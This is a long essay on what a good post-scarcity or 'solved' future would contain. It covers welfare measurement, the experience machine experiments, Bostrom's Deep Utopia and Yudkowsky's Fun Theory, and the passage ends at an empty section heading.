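# Specifying a Good Post-Scarcity Future: Measuring Enjoyment and Adding It Up Across People

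## What it takes to specify a good future after scarcity

Post-scarcity is a condition in which material goods are so abundant that everyone can meet their needs without having to work. Much of the writing about it is about whether and how a society could reach it. Once there, if people could have almost any life, whoever had to choose between possible futures would need a specification, which states what a good future contains, or how to rank futures, precisely enough to act on. Fields that can contribute to such a specification include welfare economics, survey research on happiness, population ethics (which studies how to value populations of different sizes) and fun theory, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt, begun in 2008, to say what would keep life worth living once people had solved their ordinary problems.

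### From abundance to a solved world

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave an early statement of the problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that this would end or nearly end the struggle for subsistence. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom from economic cares. Keynes expected them to find this difficult, because evolution had fitted human beings for striving and most of the idle rich of his day had, in his view, failed disastrously at leisure. He thought that sharing out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks might put the problem off for a while.

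Abundance would not satisfy everybody, either. Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. Growth can meet absolute needs, but relative needs rise with the general standard of living, so they may have no limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking for *The path to utopia* (2024), gives the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to order a longer one, and economic growth cannot give both of them the biggest yacht.

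In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world beyond post-scarcity, in which people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. Nobody needs human labour or effort for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature itself. Bostrom calls this a "solved world". The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that most earlier utopias still had problems but handled them better. For example, people fell ill, but everyone had good free health care.

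Daniel Smith's review, *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, sets out the stages in Bostrom's scheme, which uses "post-scarcity" a little more narrowly than the definition above. The first utopias have better government and culture. In the next, a post-scarcity utopia, resources are plentiful but people still work to make use of them. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to work. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who already lives this way but still has to brush his own teeth. Such chores disappear in a post-instrumental utopia, and in a "plastic" one people can also edit their bodies and minds as they please.

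In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains why the later stages raise a new problem. When machines take over only the jobs, a condition Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people can still turn to hobbies, sport, the arts and self-improvement. Under deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point too, because tiny robots keep the body fit during sleep and brain editing adds new skills without study.

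In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom explains what is lost by comparing practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. People have to pay rent and look after their teeth, and much of what they do follows from such necessities. Without them, something else has to determine how people spend their days, and more abundance cannot do that because abundance is what removed the necessities.

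Older dreams of plenty are of little help in specifying a good future. A medieval peasant could imagine nothing better than endless food and rest, and many people now have something close to that without thinking they live in utopia. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, tells a story, which he admits may be untrue, about a community whose afterlife is like ordinary life except that the cows give more milk. People tend to wish for small changes to the life they know. Small changes are also the ones they can judge. For example, the present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia. Bostrom observes that when someone combines many such improvements, the result often stops being attractive, even to the person who chose them.

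Bostrom suggests ways to fill the gap, from intense pleasure to games with self-imposed goals. But Hammerton points out that someone can suggest that pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning without defending an account of how to weigh them against each other. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether the gain in pleasure and beauty outweighs the loss of meaning.

### Putting a number on a future

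Weighing gains in wellbeing against each other takes more than a ranking. Someone without a thermometer can still rank three days from coldest to warmest, which gives an ordinal measure. A thermometer also shows how far apart the temperatures are. If the days were at 10, 12 and 30 degrees Celsius, the second rise was nine times as large as the first. A measure that lets us compare the sizes of differences in this way is cardinal. On a cardinal scale of wellbeing, going from 4 to 5 is as large a gain as going from 8 to 9.

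The nine-to-one ratio between the two temperature rises is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale, because the two scales put zero in different places. For example, 20 is double 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, we can't say that one future is twice as good as another without first fixing a zero.

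Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) do this for whole futures in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which leaves about one chance in ten thousand of doing better. "Eutopia" ordinarily means a future that is very good to live in, but they use it for a future with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of that value.

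Moorhouse and MacAskill define those percentages using gambles. They set the value of human extinction (with no morally valuable successor) at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A future that is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future scores 0.3 and is not even mostly great, while one that scores 0.95 is a eutopia. By the same reasoning, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future exactly when a coin flip between eutopia and extinction is better than having that other future for certain. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so moving from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%.

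The method only works for moral views that meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational choice under risk:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
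- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change which is better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views fail here, for instance because they leave certain pairs of futures with no comparison at all.

In what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to swap this future for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction has scored it above 0.5, as at least mostly great. Because caution about the gamble is already part of the value in this framework, nobody using it can say that eutopia would be ten times better but that the gamble is still too risky to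 take.

The gambles define a scale, but a future's score on it depends on the moral view used. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 if value has a fairly low ceiling. It scores 0.0001 if value keeps growing with the resources people put to good use, because this utopia leaves nearly all of the reachable universe unused. They conclude that most of the futures people would be pleased with score low on most plausible views.

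One of their reasons is a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, roughly a fourteenth as much. A single bad factor is enough to make the score low. Four perfect factors and one at 0.1 multiply to 0.1, although their average is 0.82. Someone who thinks the factors should be averaged would call this future mostly great. The model does not settle whether to multiply or average, but it shows that the rule for combining goods can matter as much as the goods themselves.

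### Three accounts of wellbeing

Most proposals put wellbeing, or how well a life goes for the person living it, near the centre of a good future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses the words "good for", because a gift to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The definitions below are based on the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020).

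Hedonism is the claim that wellbeing consists in a positive balance of pleasure over pain, both understood broadly. On this view, the only thing that makes a life go better is enjoyment, meaning how good an experience feels to the person at the time.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, whether or not they feel satisfied. Someone who wants to have climbed Everest wants to have really done it, so a false memory of the summit would not fulfill that desire. Versions of the theory differ over which desires matter, and some include only those that a fully informed person would have.

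According to objective list theories, some things make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. These lists usually include friendship, knowledge, success, virtue and health.

These categories overlap. Some philosophers analyse pleasure itself as a kind of satisfied desire, and life satisfaction, the overall judgment of one's life that many surveys ask for, could be a separate theory or a summary of a person's largest desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's division and proposes a broader classification.

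For most decisions today the choice of account makes little difference, because money, health and education make people better off on all three. There are exceptions. The Happier Lives Institute, for example, cites findings that a high income does more for life satisfaction than for moment-to-moment happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the general agreement between the accounts as an accident of present circumstances, and it would end in a solved world. A civilisation able to design minds could fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no friendships, knowledge or projects. A hedonist might consider such a future close to ideal, while a defender of the objective list might see almost nothing of value in it.

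### What counts, and what to do with it

The online essay *A Formula for Fun*, which began as a joke and became half serious, splits the task into deciding what counts as fun, in the sense of truly good experience, and deciding what function of it people should maximise. It then treats fun as a field defined over every being, place and moment, and proposes a formula for it.

People can agree completely on what counts and still disagree about the function that combines wellbeing across people. Suppose everyone accepts the same measure of wellbeing and must choose between two futures. In the first, ten people each have a wellbeing of 8. In the second, nine people have 10 and one has 1. Someone who adds up wellbeing will pick the second, by 91 to 80, while someone who looks to the worst-off person will pick the first, by 8 to 1.

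One reader of the essay replied that the only hard question is what counts, and that once fun has a measurable definition, including how it adds up over time and across populations, all that remains is to increase it. But the dispute over the ten people would then become a dispute about the definition.

Another reader rejected the question of what to maximise. The reader objected that a good future is not a quantity for people whose ethics centres on duties, virtues, liberty, tradition, God or the projects a person keeps choosing, and that describing their hopes as a function to maximise distorts them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has made a related case about single lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that success in one's aims and good personal relations both matter, but that no theory is ever likely to explain how to compare them, because so much depends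 on context. The encyclopedia's answer is that people do compare such things, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from friends and family.

The objection is strongest against formulas that add up the value of separate moments. A life that starts badly and improves may be better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if the moments in each add up to the same total. The objection is weaker against ranking in general, because a person can rank whole lives, or whole futures, with their shape taken into account. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that putting a value on every outcome does not commit anyone to always bringing about the best one. Someone may think a future is better and still refuse to break a promise to bring it about.

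Ranking futures starts with deciding what counts as good in a life. The next step is to measure that good in one person, on a cardinal scale if it will be added up later. Two people who both answer "7" on a survey may not feel equally good, so the third step is interpersonal comparison, the judgement that one person's gain or level of wellbeing is larger than another's. With a common scale, it is possible to choose an aggregation rule, which turns many people's wellbeing into one ranking of futures. Choosing the rule includes deciding whether the thousandth near-identical joy counts as much as the first. The result then needs a check on whom it favours, because a simple sum could direct everything to a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than a human does. An alternative is to specify rules for living together and let people choose the contents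 of their own lives, which will appeal most to those who don't think of a good future as a quantity.

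## Deciding what counts: pleasure, wants or a list of goods

A civilisation that can design minds has to choose between hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, while someone trying to improve lives today can mostly put off that choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the objective goods people now say they want, such as friendship, usually make them feel better too. Designers of minds could break that link, for example by creating beings that get everything they want but feel almost nothing.

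Choosing the wrong account could then waste most of a future's value. If the objective list is correct, it would be a mistake to fill the future with permanently blissful "happiness machines". But if only pleasure matters, people could lose almost as much by choosing lives full of friendship, striving and discovery. Suppose one such life yields 10 units of pleasure and uses resources that could have run a hundred happiness machines at 10 units each. A hedonist who adds up pleasure would value this future at 1% of the one people turned down. Keeping human life roughly as it is would therefore not be a safe default.

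### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that can give people any experience they want. The person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brain, and believes they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In a 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of one's life.

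Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine. If a life were only as good as it feels from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse it, because it offers better feelings than their own lives do. He concluded that people care about something besides experience, and suggested three reasons they might refuse. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and nobody can say whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

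Nozick then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn people into the sort of person they want to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. Nozick still found these disturbing, because the machines would live people's lives for them.

Nozick also makes the point without science fiction. An artist takes pride in work that critics secretly mock, and has a spouse who is having affairs and children who only pretend to love their parent. The artist never finds out and feels happy throughout. Few people would want such a life for their children. The artist enjoys the success and love only because they seem real, and so wants them to be real.

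Nozick's position belongs with the objective lists, because he holds that contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it. On a desire theory, whether plugging into the machine is good for someone depends on what that person wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a minority of people want to plug in, and that a standard desire theory implies they would be better off if they did.

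The encyclopedia also separates two ways of arguing from the refusals. The first infers that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it, which doesn't follow, since most people could be wrong. The second is better: many people care about reality, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable. The second argument fails if something else explains the refusals better, and since 2010 several researchers have run experiments to test whether something does.

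### What people choose, and why

Most people asked Nozick's original question say they would not plug into the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 16% said they would plug in. Philosophers answer similarly. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 13% of 1,642 philosophers would enter the machine or leaned towards it, while 77% would not or leaned against it.

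In an experiment described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. The students imagined being told that their brains had been plugged into the machine by mistake and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. They could stay connected or go back to reality. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected. The figure was 87% among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

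The prison result has little bearing on Nozick's argument, because Nozick asked readers to set aside extremely bad alternatives. The Monaco result is more relevant. People who care about reality have a reason to leave for Monaco, and so do people who care only about pleasure, if a rich artist's life is as enjoyable as it sounds. Yet half the students chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. But Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that each group had only 24 students, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. And Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's design only reverses the bias, since the familiar life is now the one in the machine.

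In a 2013 study, Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is more familiar to him, and he must now choose one for good. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Of the students, 55% said that the machine would be best for him.

That is about 40 points more than in Nozick's version, and Weijers used intermediate versions to find the source of the difference. Rewriting the scenario to remove irrelevant worries, such as the machine breaking down, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. An earlier run with other students found the same 12-point difference for the last step. Only that step isolates the status quo, although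 choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias toward one's own present life. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 points of an 84% refusal rate. Even in the Boris version, 45% chose reality over a much more enjoyable life.

Weijers first argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explained the refusals. After the Boris study, Weijers concluded more cautiously that the least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

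Some of what looks like bias may be attachment to particular people. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine may lose every relationship they have. Weijers followed this up with two online surveys. In the first, each machine served one person, who would meet no other real people inside, and 42% of 140 respondents thought they should accept a place. In the second, all of the respondent's family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of 101 respondents thought they should accept. So a good part of what people want from reality seems to be other people's company. A shared virtual world could provide that. Nozick admitted that a tank in which everyone shares the same illusion might be less objectionable, but he still opposed it.

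*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world.

Rowland thinks these experiments test the wrong thing, because the machine always offers a different amount of pleasure from reality. In Rowland's version of the Boris story, the two lives are equally long and happy. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

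About 10% chose the machine in Rowland's study and 55% in Weijers's. The two results are compatible, because many people may believe, as Rowland suggests, that reality matters but that pleasure matters more. Suppose Boris would get 5 units of pleasure a day in reality and 9 in the machine, and that contact with reality is worth *r* units. Reality is better only if 5 + *r* is more than 9, so anyone who puts *r* below 4 will choose the machine. When both lives offer 5 units of pleasure, any *r* above zero favours reality.

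The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry is sympathetic to hedonism, rejects Rowland's study because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this and reports that only one of the 73 gave such an explanation, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. The encyclopedia's other objection, which it calls the "freebie problem", is harder to answer. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts should still choose reality when doing so sacrifices no pleasure. Rowland's result therefore shows only that people give reality some weight, which could be tiny.

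Two other studies described in the encyclopedia are closer to what designers of a solved world might offer. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a daily pill that makes nearly all experiences pleasant but does not change how people perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may explain part of the rise, but the result also suggests that many people object to the illusion more than to artificial pleasure. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want to achieve. According to the encyclopedia, a question about everyone may lead people to judge what is morally right instead of what is good for the beings concerned, and the respondents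 may also have imagined the high as boring or disgusting.

### Bostrom's five defences

In Bostrom's solved world, technology produces every practical result that human effort could, much like Nozick's result machine. *Deep Utopia* offers five defences against the loss of purpose that follows.

Pleasure is the simplest candidate, and hedonists think nothing else counts. In a post-scarcity future, people could safely edit their brains to live in perfect bliss. The *Book Review* accepts that they would not feel bored and could even feel a deep sense of meaning. But this would still seem like cheating to many people, because the feelings would not be a response to anything that deserved them.

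Bostrom also appeals to the texture of experience, meaning its richness or beauty apart from its pleasantness. People could acquire a great critic's taste, or the capacity to enjoy art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. They could also contemplate scientific truths that others had discovered. This defence will satisfy anyone who thinks that only mental states matter but that pleasure isn't the only good one. It also fits an objective list that includes knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, though a convincing illusion of understanding would not count as knowledge. The *Book Review* asks whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate, and reports that Bostrom is unsure.

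The third defence is activity that people do for its own sake. The *Book Review* pictures an aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and settles down by the fire with Jane Austen. Nobody would call this happiness fake. An objective list can count such activity as good in itself, and a desire theory will count it if it is what the person wants to do. But this life lacks drama and the chance of failure, which some people also want. Deep redundancy could also weaken this defence. Someone who enjoys learning Italian partly in order to speak it would lose that reason once brain editing could install the language overnight.

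For people who want something to strive for, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose. They could take on tasks that AI designs to stretch them, or set themselves a goal such as climbing Everest on foot. Being able to take a helicopter to the top would spoil the climb no more than it does now. A desire theory supports this most directly, since the climber wants to reach the summit on foot and does. A list of goods that includes achievement also supports it, if achievements count even when nobody needs them.

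The *Book Review* doubts that sport would stay interesting. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could tell weightlifters exactly how much they could lift in two years. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one. This is a serious problem for contests, which depend on uncertainty about who will win, but less of a problem for a climb that someone wants to make anyway. Bostrom also suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, so that the climb would have a real effect on somebody's life. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. It also raises a difficulty for desire theories, because if a desire counts even when someone adopts it only in order to fulfil it, people can raise their wellbeing as much as they like by wanting easy things.

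The reviewer is more enthusiastic about having zones where the technology doesn't work and a fall on the mountain can kill, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. Someone would then have to decide what happens when a dying climber changes their mind and calls for help.

Social and cultural entanglement is the last defence. Some things have value only if a particular person does them. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish to be remembered by them. Objective lists that include relationships or virtue support this defence. So do desire theories on which fulfilling people's wishes after they die is good for them, which would mean the grandmother benefits too. The *Book Review* objects that superintelligent people might find out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, religious ritual loses its basis, and if one is, worship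 might become routine. The reviewer also wonders how people could atone when they could edit out the wish to sin. These objections don't apply to the grandmother's wish, or to a community that cares about its football team. Bostrom barely discusses politics, which the reviewer adds as another source of purpose because people would still disagree about questions like the dying climber.

Some people may accept all five defences and still think that life in a solved world would lack meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and redundant people would produce none. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, and would have better opportunities to do so than we do. Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but notes that Bostrom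 doesn't systematically defend the theory against its rivals. For someone writing a specification, that leaves open whether a future is missing something important if its people appreciate the good but aren't needed to produce it.

### The case for pleasure alone

Hedonists can explain why knowledge, friendship and success seem valuable without putting them on a list. On their view, winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better because of the pleasure it brings the winner, and a prize that never affected the winner's experience would do the winner no good. Ordinary judgement gives some support to the idea that only what affects someone's consciousness can be good or bad for them. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found in a series of studies that people's use of "happy", "doing well" and even "good life" depended far more on a person's inner state than on outside conditions.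 Outside conditions may still count a little, which would fit the pattern in the Boris experiments.

Hedonists also argue that many refusals of the machine have nothing to do with the refuser's own good. Some people who refused told researchers that they had responsibilities to others or could not abandon a husband and son, though Nozick had said to ignore such things. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) similarly argue that when two lives feel exactly the same, people may prefer the real one for moral reasons, because it also does some good for the world. Even a committed hedonist might refuse on moral grounds, because they could stay outside and persuade two other people to plug in, producing more total happiness.

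Another reply is that dislike of a life of pure pleasure comes from a failure of imagination. Bostrom argues that artificial bliss disgusts us because the nearest things we know, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. The *Book Review* describes a better kind of bliss, in which someone walks through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, then walks somewhere else in the afternoon and feels an entirely different blend. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a free and prosperous society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. If hedonism is true, bliss by brain editing would be an obvious candidate for such a ban.

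Evidence suggests that some people fail to imagine the scenario as described. In Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the set-up, such as doubting that the machine would work. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help. Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. Weijers also counted people who called the machine scary or unnatural as having imagined too much. According to the encyclopedia, this is unfair because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's reasons for refusing it.

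The appeal to imagination is a good reply to people who expect bliss to be dull or squalid. It is a much weaker reply to Nozick's example of the deceived artist, whose happiness is easy to imagine because it feels just like that of an artist with loyal friends. Anyone who would still choose the loyal friends is objecting to something other than the quality of the pleasure. Nozick also asked readers who would plug in to notice whether they had first wanted to refuse, then talked themselves out of it because they held a theory on which only experiences matter. A hedonist can reply that the experiments have cast doubt on these first reactions. The evidence so far is strong enough that a specifier should not dismiss a future of intense pleasure out of hand, but too weak to justify a future that contains nothing else.

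### What each account requires people to measure

Someone who decides that pleasure is what counts has to measure how experiences feel, moment by moment, in every being that can have them. Most happiness research doesn't measure this. According to the Happier Lives Institute, the most common survey question has people rate their overall satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and two people who feel equally good all day may answer differently. Nozick calls a feeling pleasurable if the person wants it partly for how it feels, so a measure of pleasure under his definition has to cover what people want as well as what they feel.

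A desire theory requires knowing what people want, how strongly they want it and whether they have it. Asking them is not enough, because the deceived artist would report complete success, and only someone who checked on the critics and the spouse could discover the error. The specifier would also need a rule about which desires count, because anyone able to design minds could get a perfect score by creating beings that want only what they already have.

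An objective list needs a separate measure for each good, and the specifier also has to know how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Rowland's design holds pleasure equal to test whether people give a good any weight at all. To estimate how much weight they give reality, researchers could vary how much more pleasant Boris's life in the machine would be and look for the point at which opinion divides evenly. How much people value reality is evidence of how much it is worth, but not proof. Most lists also include pleasant experience, so a specifier who chooses a list needs the hedonist's measure too.

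## Fun theory's requirements for a life worth living

An objective list can include friendship, knowledge and achievement without describing what it would be like to have them day after day. Yudkowsky took up that question in the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009. "Fun" here means roughly what the ancient Greeks called eudaimonia, a flourishing life, so it covers love and learning as well as amusement. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the posts into advice for anyone trying to imagine a world where people might want to live, but most of the reasoning is in the individual posts.

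### The complaint about dull utopias

George Orwell had complained about utopias long before, in the essay *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* (2020), a wiki page on the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, quotes the part about Heaven. Orwell observed that Christian writers either call Heaven indescribable or describe gold, precious stones and endless hymns, but never manage to describe a place where an ordinary person would actively want to be. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) quotes another part, about the rational horses in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*. Orwell found them dreary because they live without quarrels or disorder but also without passion, and seem almost glad to die.

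According to Yudkowsky, these places are appealing to hear about but would be poor places to live. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody works in Heaven, but might not be having much fun two months after arriving. So the first law is to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while. The second is to leave out activities that people only think they ought to enjoy. Believers are supposed to like singing hymns, so none of them can point out that singing them for eternity sounds boring.

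A reader who had been to Bible college objected that the last chapters of Revelation don't mention endless singing, and that their gold and jewels are symbols. The reader may be right about scripture, but Orwell was writing about how people usually portray Heaven.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for wanting to do better than these writers. If nobody can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work towards one, and critics of life extension already treat boredom as a decisive objection. Fun theory is also a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. A designer who permitted hardship in order to teach responsibility and self-reliance could have made a much better world for that purpose. Finally, working out the details shows how many different things a good life needs. According to LessWrong, people who imagine future societies often propose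 to maximise one of these things, such as pleasure, at the expense of all the others. Fun theory is therefore closer to an objective list theory than to hedonism.

### Challenge in place of drudgery

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work. People would need something to do, so they might play computer games. But good games take effort, so programs would help the players who got stuck. It would then be simpler to make the games easier to begin with, since players could collect gold and points faster. Eventually, people would sit looking at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

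Yudkowsky points out that a good game is itself a kind of work, so the aim should be to remove low-quality work and make room for high-quality work. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) applies this to online games and suggests that World of Warcraft lost something valuable when it removed the work. But players like different things. One reader of *High Challenge* had spent more than 1,000 hours in World of Warcraft and liked its clear goals, visible progress and steady trickle of rewards. Another enjoyed games only after failing at them repeatedly.

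Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. Someone who has happily spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should still buy one from an alien for thirty dollars, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of the research. But such goals can't give a very long life its meaning, because they end once people achieve them. For that, people need activities that are valuable while they are doing them. Yudkowsky calls an activity like a good race four-dimensional because its value is spread over time, and a state like a world without cancer three-dimensional because it is a way things are at one moment.

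Yudkowsky thinks it matters that a remembered race really happened, that the runner used their own skill and could have lost, and that somebody was there to experience it. Nozick would have agreed, and the experience machine studies give this view some support. One reader replied that memories are physically part of the present, so a three-dimensional state that includes them leaves nothing out. But a false memory of running a race could be identical to a true one, so the state can leave out whether the race happened.

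### Improvement, self-reliance and lasting consequences

People get used to good things. A month after buying a sports car, the owner no longer finds it quite so wonderful. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, and in *Continuous Improvement* (2009) Yudkowsky finds it unsurprising, because evolution rarely favors animals that are content with what they have. If people keep adapting, their lives have to keep improving to go on feeling good.

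This argument is stronger the more fully people adapt. Suppose someone feels only the difference between their present life and the life they are used to. A person who has lived at a steady 9 for years then feels 0, while a person who has just risen from 3 to 4 feels 1. If people adapt only halfway, subtracting half of what they are used to, the first person feels 4.5 and the second 2.5, so the steady life is better. A reader of *Continuous Improvement* raised the opposite worry, that no amount of improvement would make continuous happiness possible.

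Yudkowsky adds that people should look forward to the improvements without knowing what they will be, so that each one is a pleasant surprise. He says they should also keep having new experiences that teach them something, and grow more intelligent at a pace that lets them absorb what has already happened to them.

The laws on self-reliance start from the observation that hunter-gatherers made their own bows and flutes. Futuristic utopias tend to offer people more and more buttons that do things they understand less and less. *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) accepts that civilisation now depends on extreme specialisation, but suggests that people with power to spare could use it to acquire strengths of their own. Similarly, reading a fact in a book can be less fun than discovering it. Readers objected that hunter-gatherers also divided their labour, and that most people would rather buy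 a well-made tool than make their own.

Yudkowsky also wants people's actions to have lasting consequences. Someone could play one superb video game after another and still not have a life story, because nothing in one game would affect the next. A reader pointed out that virtual experiences needn't be isolated, since people can learn from them, talk about them and compete in them. That seems right, and it limits the law to experiences that have no lasting effects.

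### Small communities and superior minds

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with the size of social groups in 36 genera of primates. Neocortex size explained 76% of the variation in group size. Extrapolating to humans gave a natural group size of 148, with a confidence interval from 100 to 230. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of this number more or less bogus, and notes that hunter-gatherer bands usually have 30 to 50 members. But modern societies are far too large by any of these figures.

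One consequence is that people live under rules made by officials and executives they will never meet. Another is that they compare themselves with the richest and most attractive people in the world, whom they see in the media every day. Suppose there are 200 skills that people know about and admire. Everyone in a band of 50 could be the best at one of them, but among six billion people at most 200 could be, or one in thirty million.

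Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000. This preference reflects what Keynes called relative needs, and smaller communities are a way to meet more of these needs without changing human nature. One reader doubted that relative position matters so much, since people choose to migrate to rich countries. Another replied that some immigrants to Canada had been despondent for a while because their social position fell even though their incomes rose.

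Being outclassed by other humans is already a problem, and a utopia might also contain beings that do everything better than any human. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), using the Culture, the spacefaring civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and can have almost anything they ask for. Vastly superior artificial intelligences called Minds run it. Yudkowsky compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. The children fight the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her, so they are hardly the main characters. In the same way, the Minds can do without the Culture's humans, even though people need to be needed.

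Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that humans should remain the most intelligent beings forever. People could gradually grow into Minds themselves, and new people could have a different emotional makeup that leaves them untroubled by their superiors. A powerful AI might also lack consciousness and stay out of people's lives. A reader objected that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once instead of gradually, and would then overshadow everyone else. Preventing that means limiting one person's intelligence because other people aren't ready for it.

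### Harmful options and changes to minds

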